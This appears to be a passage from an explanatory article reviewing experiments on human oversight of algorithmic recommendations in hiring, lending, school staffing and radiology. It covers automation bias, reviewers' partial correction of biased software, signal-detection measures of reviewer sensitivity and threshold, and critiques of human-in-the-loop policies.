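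The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps better, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time.

This was enough to change who succeeded. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, and with the generic model it turned into a preference for men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair model did not remove the nationality bias.

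A small calculation shows how weak adherence can have this effect. Suppose reviewers choose between a man and a woman 1,000 times and would pick 500 women without software. The software recommends the man in 800 cases and the woman in 200, and the reviewers follow it 55 per cent of the time. They reject 45 per cent of the recommendations, which looks like vigorous oversight, but they pick 470 women, 30 fewer than they would have picked on their own.

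EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit that summarised the study, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first claim follows from the results, but the second is less clear because the experiment compared professionals using the software with professionals deciding alone. In the example, the software would have picked only 200 women without reviewers, so the reviewers removed most of its bias, though largely by ignoring the software.

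The professionals also had a financial incentive to discriminate, since most would have earned more by following either model every time. The experiment therefore tested whether people would give up income to avoid discriminating, and whether they could recognise a biased recommendation. Many employers put their staff in a similar position. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

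### Choosing among equally good candidates

*No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 study by Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington and Indiana University, found much stronger adherence. The researchers asked 528 American adults, recruited online, to screen CVs for four jobs each. Few of the participants worked as recruiters. For each job, they had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates. Four candidates were qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who picked three qualified people therefore had to favour one racial group.

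Without recommendations, participants had a 49 per cent chance of favouring the White candidates for high-status jobs. The chance rose to 90 per cent when simulated software recommended only the White candidates, and fell to 9 per cent when it recommended only the others. When the software had a milder bias, based on how real language models rank CVs, participants favoured White candidates at almost exactly the rate the software did. Even some participants who considered the recommendations poor or unimportant shifted towards them.

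The result probably differs from the European one partly because the researchers had made the qualified candidates equally good. Nothing in a CV contradicted the recommendation, and following it did not mean choosing a weaker candidate. Even a participant who read every word would have found no mistake, because recommending two good White candidates for one job is defensible and the bias showed only across many cases. The study is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are careless, but it supports the British unions' case for monitoring aggregated data. In a commentary for Brookings, the researchers argue that rules requiring a "human in the loop" fall short because people cannot adequately spot and correct such bias.

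### When the file contradicts the score

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) reports an older set of Dutch experiments in which participants acted as a school board and decided which of three new teachers to let go. Each teacher had a written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10, and the scores came from either an algorithm or human consultants. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had a reason to disagree with the score.

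The researchers ran this three times:

- Among 605 members of the public, 11.5 per cent followed the algorithm's score and 11.9 per cent the consultants'.
- Among another 904, people were more likely to act on a low score if the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name, whoever had produced the score. The researchers call this selective adherence.
- Among 1,345 civil servants, the pattern was reversed. In the sample used for this comparison, 5 per cent followed a low score for a teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name and 8.3 per cent for one with a typical Dutch name. They also followed the algorithm less often than the consultants.

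None of the three studies found automation bias. They found evidence of selective adherence among members of the public but not among civil servants. The civil servants took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities relied on an algorithm that used nationality to assess people. The researchers think the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination, but accept that some may have wanted to appear unprejudiced.

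The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports the finding that people don't generally defer to software, although the Washington study limits that finding. People seem to resist a score when a written evaluation contradicts it and follow it when nothing does. The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove this, but the pattern fits the Dutch data protection authority's advice that reviewers should have information the algorithm lacks.

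Reviewers who resist the software may also be wrong. The Dutch participants read that the score predicted performance with 95 per cent accuracy, and nearly nine in ten ignored it. Because the teachers were fictional, there is no way to check whether the participants were right to do so.

Doctors' decisions are easier to check for errors. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) on mistaken assumptions about oversight, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from software. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced their accuracy, whatever their experience. The radiologists could see the evidence, but mammograms need interpreting, and the suggestions apparently affected how they read them.

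### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Field data from Denmark are more favourable to human review. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates from a database of over 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through this list before searching the database themselves, or skip it. They did not see candidates' names, photos or gender.

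The researchers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted. A ratio of 1 means the shares were equal, and a lower ratio means recruiters contacted a smaller share of the women.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|
| Software alone, all vacancies | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.854 |
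| of these, candidates taken from the list | 0.791 |
| of these, candidates found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

For the vacancies where recruiters used the list, automatically contacting the software's top candidates would have given a ratio of 0.710. The recruiters' own choices from the list gave a ratio of 0.791, so the recruiters corrected part of the imbalance even though they could not see which candidates were women.

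The finding that recruiters did best with the software is less secure. Recruiters chose when to use the list, partly according to the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed. If they used it more for jobs that suit the women in the database, the ratio would rise even if the software had no effect. The ratio also compares contacted candidates with everyone in the database, so a vacancy for a bricklayer will usually lower it even if the recruiter is fair. Kaya also works for Jobindex. Still, the data come from recruiters filling real jobs over 27 months, which a laboratory study cannot provide.

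### Noticing a mistake and acting on it

A reviewer may fail to correct a wrong output because she does not recognise the error, or because she has doubts but lets it through. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) separates these failures with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect things under uncertainty. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is how readily she reports an error given the same evidence.

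To calculate them, one needs the hit rate H, the share of wrong outputs she changes, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of right outputs she changes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard formulas:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 5 per cent becomes −1.64. A higher threshold means she wants more evidence before intervening.

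Suppose software makes 1,000 loan recommendations and 100 are wrong. An officer overrides 50 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 45 of the 900 right ones. Her sensitivity is 1.64. Her manager then tells her to override more often. She has learned nothing new about loans, so her sensitivity stays the same and her threshold for overriding falls.

| | Wrong ones corrected | Right ones spoiled | Mistakes left |
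|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The officer as she is | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| The same officer, urged to override more | 70 | 118 | 148 |
| An officer with higher sensitivity | 70 | 45 | 75 |

The manager's advice leaves the bank with more mistakes than it would have had without any review. The officer catches 20 more errors but creates 73 new ones, because right recommendations are nine times as common as wrong ones. Her override rate nearly doubles, from 9.5 to 18.8 per cent, which an inspector might take as a sign of meaningful review.

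Urging her to intervene can still be sensible if the software is bad. With 400 wrong recommendations in 1,000, the same change in her threshold reduces the remaining mistakes from 230 to 199. It can also be sensible if the two kinds of mistake are not equally serious. The best threshold depends on this ratio:

(chance that an output is right ÷ chance that it is wrong) × (cost of spoiling a right output ÷ cost of missing a wrong one)

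If both mistakes are equally serious and one output in ten is wrong, the ratio is nine, so the officer should override only if what she sees is at least nine times as likely with a wrong recommendation as with a right one. If missing an error is three times as serious as overriding a correct recommendation, the ratio drops to three. In the example with 100 wrong recommendations, following the manager's advice does more good than harm once missing an error is about 3.7 times as serious. That could easily be true of a benefits office, where a family may lose its home after a wrongful refusal, while a wrongful payment costs the office some money.

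Langer and colleagues point out that counting wrong outputs in cases of discrimination requires first choosing a standard of fairness. If the company that built the software and the one using it disagree on that standard, a court can hardly establish that the software unduly influenced a reviewer, according to *Automation bias in the AI Act*. The paper adds that, for now, expert testimony seems to be the only workable way to prove such influence.

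### How a recommendation shifts the threshold

Software can change a reviewer's decision threshold without changing how often she is right. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 British adults whether a particular theme was present in sets of sixteen words. Each person judged ten sets with feedback and ten without. One group had no help, and another had tools for exploring other interpretations but no recommendation. The other three groups saw recommendations that were right 70 per cent of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with such tools.

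The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to accept that a theme was present. Their threshold was 0.19 lower than the unaided group's with a recommendation alone and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation. The group with tools alone had roughly the same threshold as the unaided group.

In fraud investigations, a lower threshold would mean accusing more people on the same evidence. Fewer missed frauds could offset the extra false accusations in the overall accuracy figure, so the employer would not notice the change. This extrapolates from an experiment with word puzzles, which measured how readily people accepted a theme, not how readily they overrule software. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their "experts" were lay people who knew more about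 the task.

### Changes that might help reviewers

The data protection supervisor recommends many ways to improve oversight but mostly does not say how large their effects are. It takes its four conditions for effective oversight from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which reports mixed results overall and inconsistent benefits from training reviewers or showing them the software's confidence level.

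Having the reviewer decide before she sees the software's output may help, and the supervisor notes that some radiology departments encourage it. In the word puzzles, people who never saw a recommendation kept their own threshold but were no more accurate. The Danish recruiters reached their best ratio after looking at the software's list first, though they had chosen the vacancies. The case for deciding first therefore rests more on reasoning than on results. Deciding first also gives the organisation a record of what the reviewer thought before the software could influence her.

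Employers could test reviewers by planting errors, as airports do with security screeners. Airport software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. The EDPS expects this to keep people attentive but gives no figures, and none of the experiments described here tried it on loans or job applications. It would at least let an employer measure the share of planted errors a reviewer catches. The test also needs correct outputs, since a reviewer could otherwise get a perfect score by rejecting everything. With few planted errors the score is unreliable, so researchers often add half to the number caught and one to the number planted, which gives someone who catches four out of four a score of 90 per cent.

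Reviewers who have only seconds need more time, but the benefit of extra minutes is less certain. In Denmark, the candidates whom recruiters contacted were more balanced than those they only viewed. When recruiters worked without the list, the ratios were 0.813 for contacted candidates and 0.687 for viewed ones. But nobody varied the time, so other differences between viewing and contacting may explain this. In the word puzzles, people with the exploration tools took 48.5 seconds on average and people with only a recommendation took 28.9, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. Time probably helps most when the file contains something that a hurried reader would miss.

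There is more direct evidence that the way an organisation presents information affects human review. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which people checked information that AI had extracted. What they learned beforehand and how the screen presented the information significantly affected how well they found errors. These were errors of fact, so the result may not extend to checking predictions about a borrower.

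Explaining a recommendation can improve or worsen a reviewer's decision. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that fairness explanations made decisions fairer in an experiment on parole. But in a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, cited by the supervisor, wrong advice on antidepressants did more damage when it came with an easily understood explanation. An explanation will probably help if it exposes a weakness in the recommendation and do harm if it only makes the recommendation sound reasonable.

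Wilson and colleagues also tried a bias test of the kind companies use in training. People who took it before screening CVs were up to 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the result merits further research but does not justify spending on training.

None of these experiments varied how reviewers were held accountable for their decisions. Practice suggests that what they are accountable for matters. Under Robodebt, an Australian system that matched tax and welfare records between 2016 and 2019, employees were supposed to check debt notices before sending them. According to the EDPS, many did not check them properly because their targets rewarded the number of notices. Accountability to their managers thus made the review worse. Protecting reviewers who overrule the software,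 as the Platform Work Directive does, addresses this problem, but none of the studies described here tested its effect on errors.

### Whether oversight excuses bad software

Ben Green, in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), argued that people cannot do what oversight policies expect of them, and that such policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can buy a poor tool, appoint an employee to oversee it and consider the problem solved, then blame the employee if something goes wrong.

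The supervisor's paper makes much the same argument three years later. Its list of mistaken assumptions includes the belief that oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings. The supervisor calls for public evaluation and approval before an organisation uses such a system, and argues that software that violates fundamental rights should be banned outright because a reviewer cannot repair it.

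The newer experiments support this conclusion better than they support Green's premise. They suggest that people can partly correct the machine. The Danish recruiters reduced the imbalance in the software's list, and the Dutch participants overruled a score that conflicted with the file. The supervisor, too, sometimes emphasises deference to machines more than its own evidence justifies. It cites the Joint Research Centre's study, which it calls a field experiment although it took place online, as a warning about organisational culture. But the study concluded that the professionals had been averse to the algorithm.

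A reviewer who removes only some of the bias may even strengthen the worry about legitimacy, because the remaining bias becomes easier to defend. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the software still tilted professionals' choices against women after they were told that it discriminated. Removing gender and nationality from the model stopped the tilt, at least for gender. An employer can make that change once, before any reviewer starts work.

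To find out whether its reviewers add anything, an organisation has to compare what the software would have decided alone, what staff decide alone and what the two decide together. Jobindex could do this because it had kept the software's list for every vacancy, including the 21,695 vacancies where recruiters never looked at the list.
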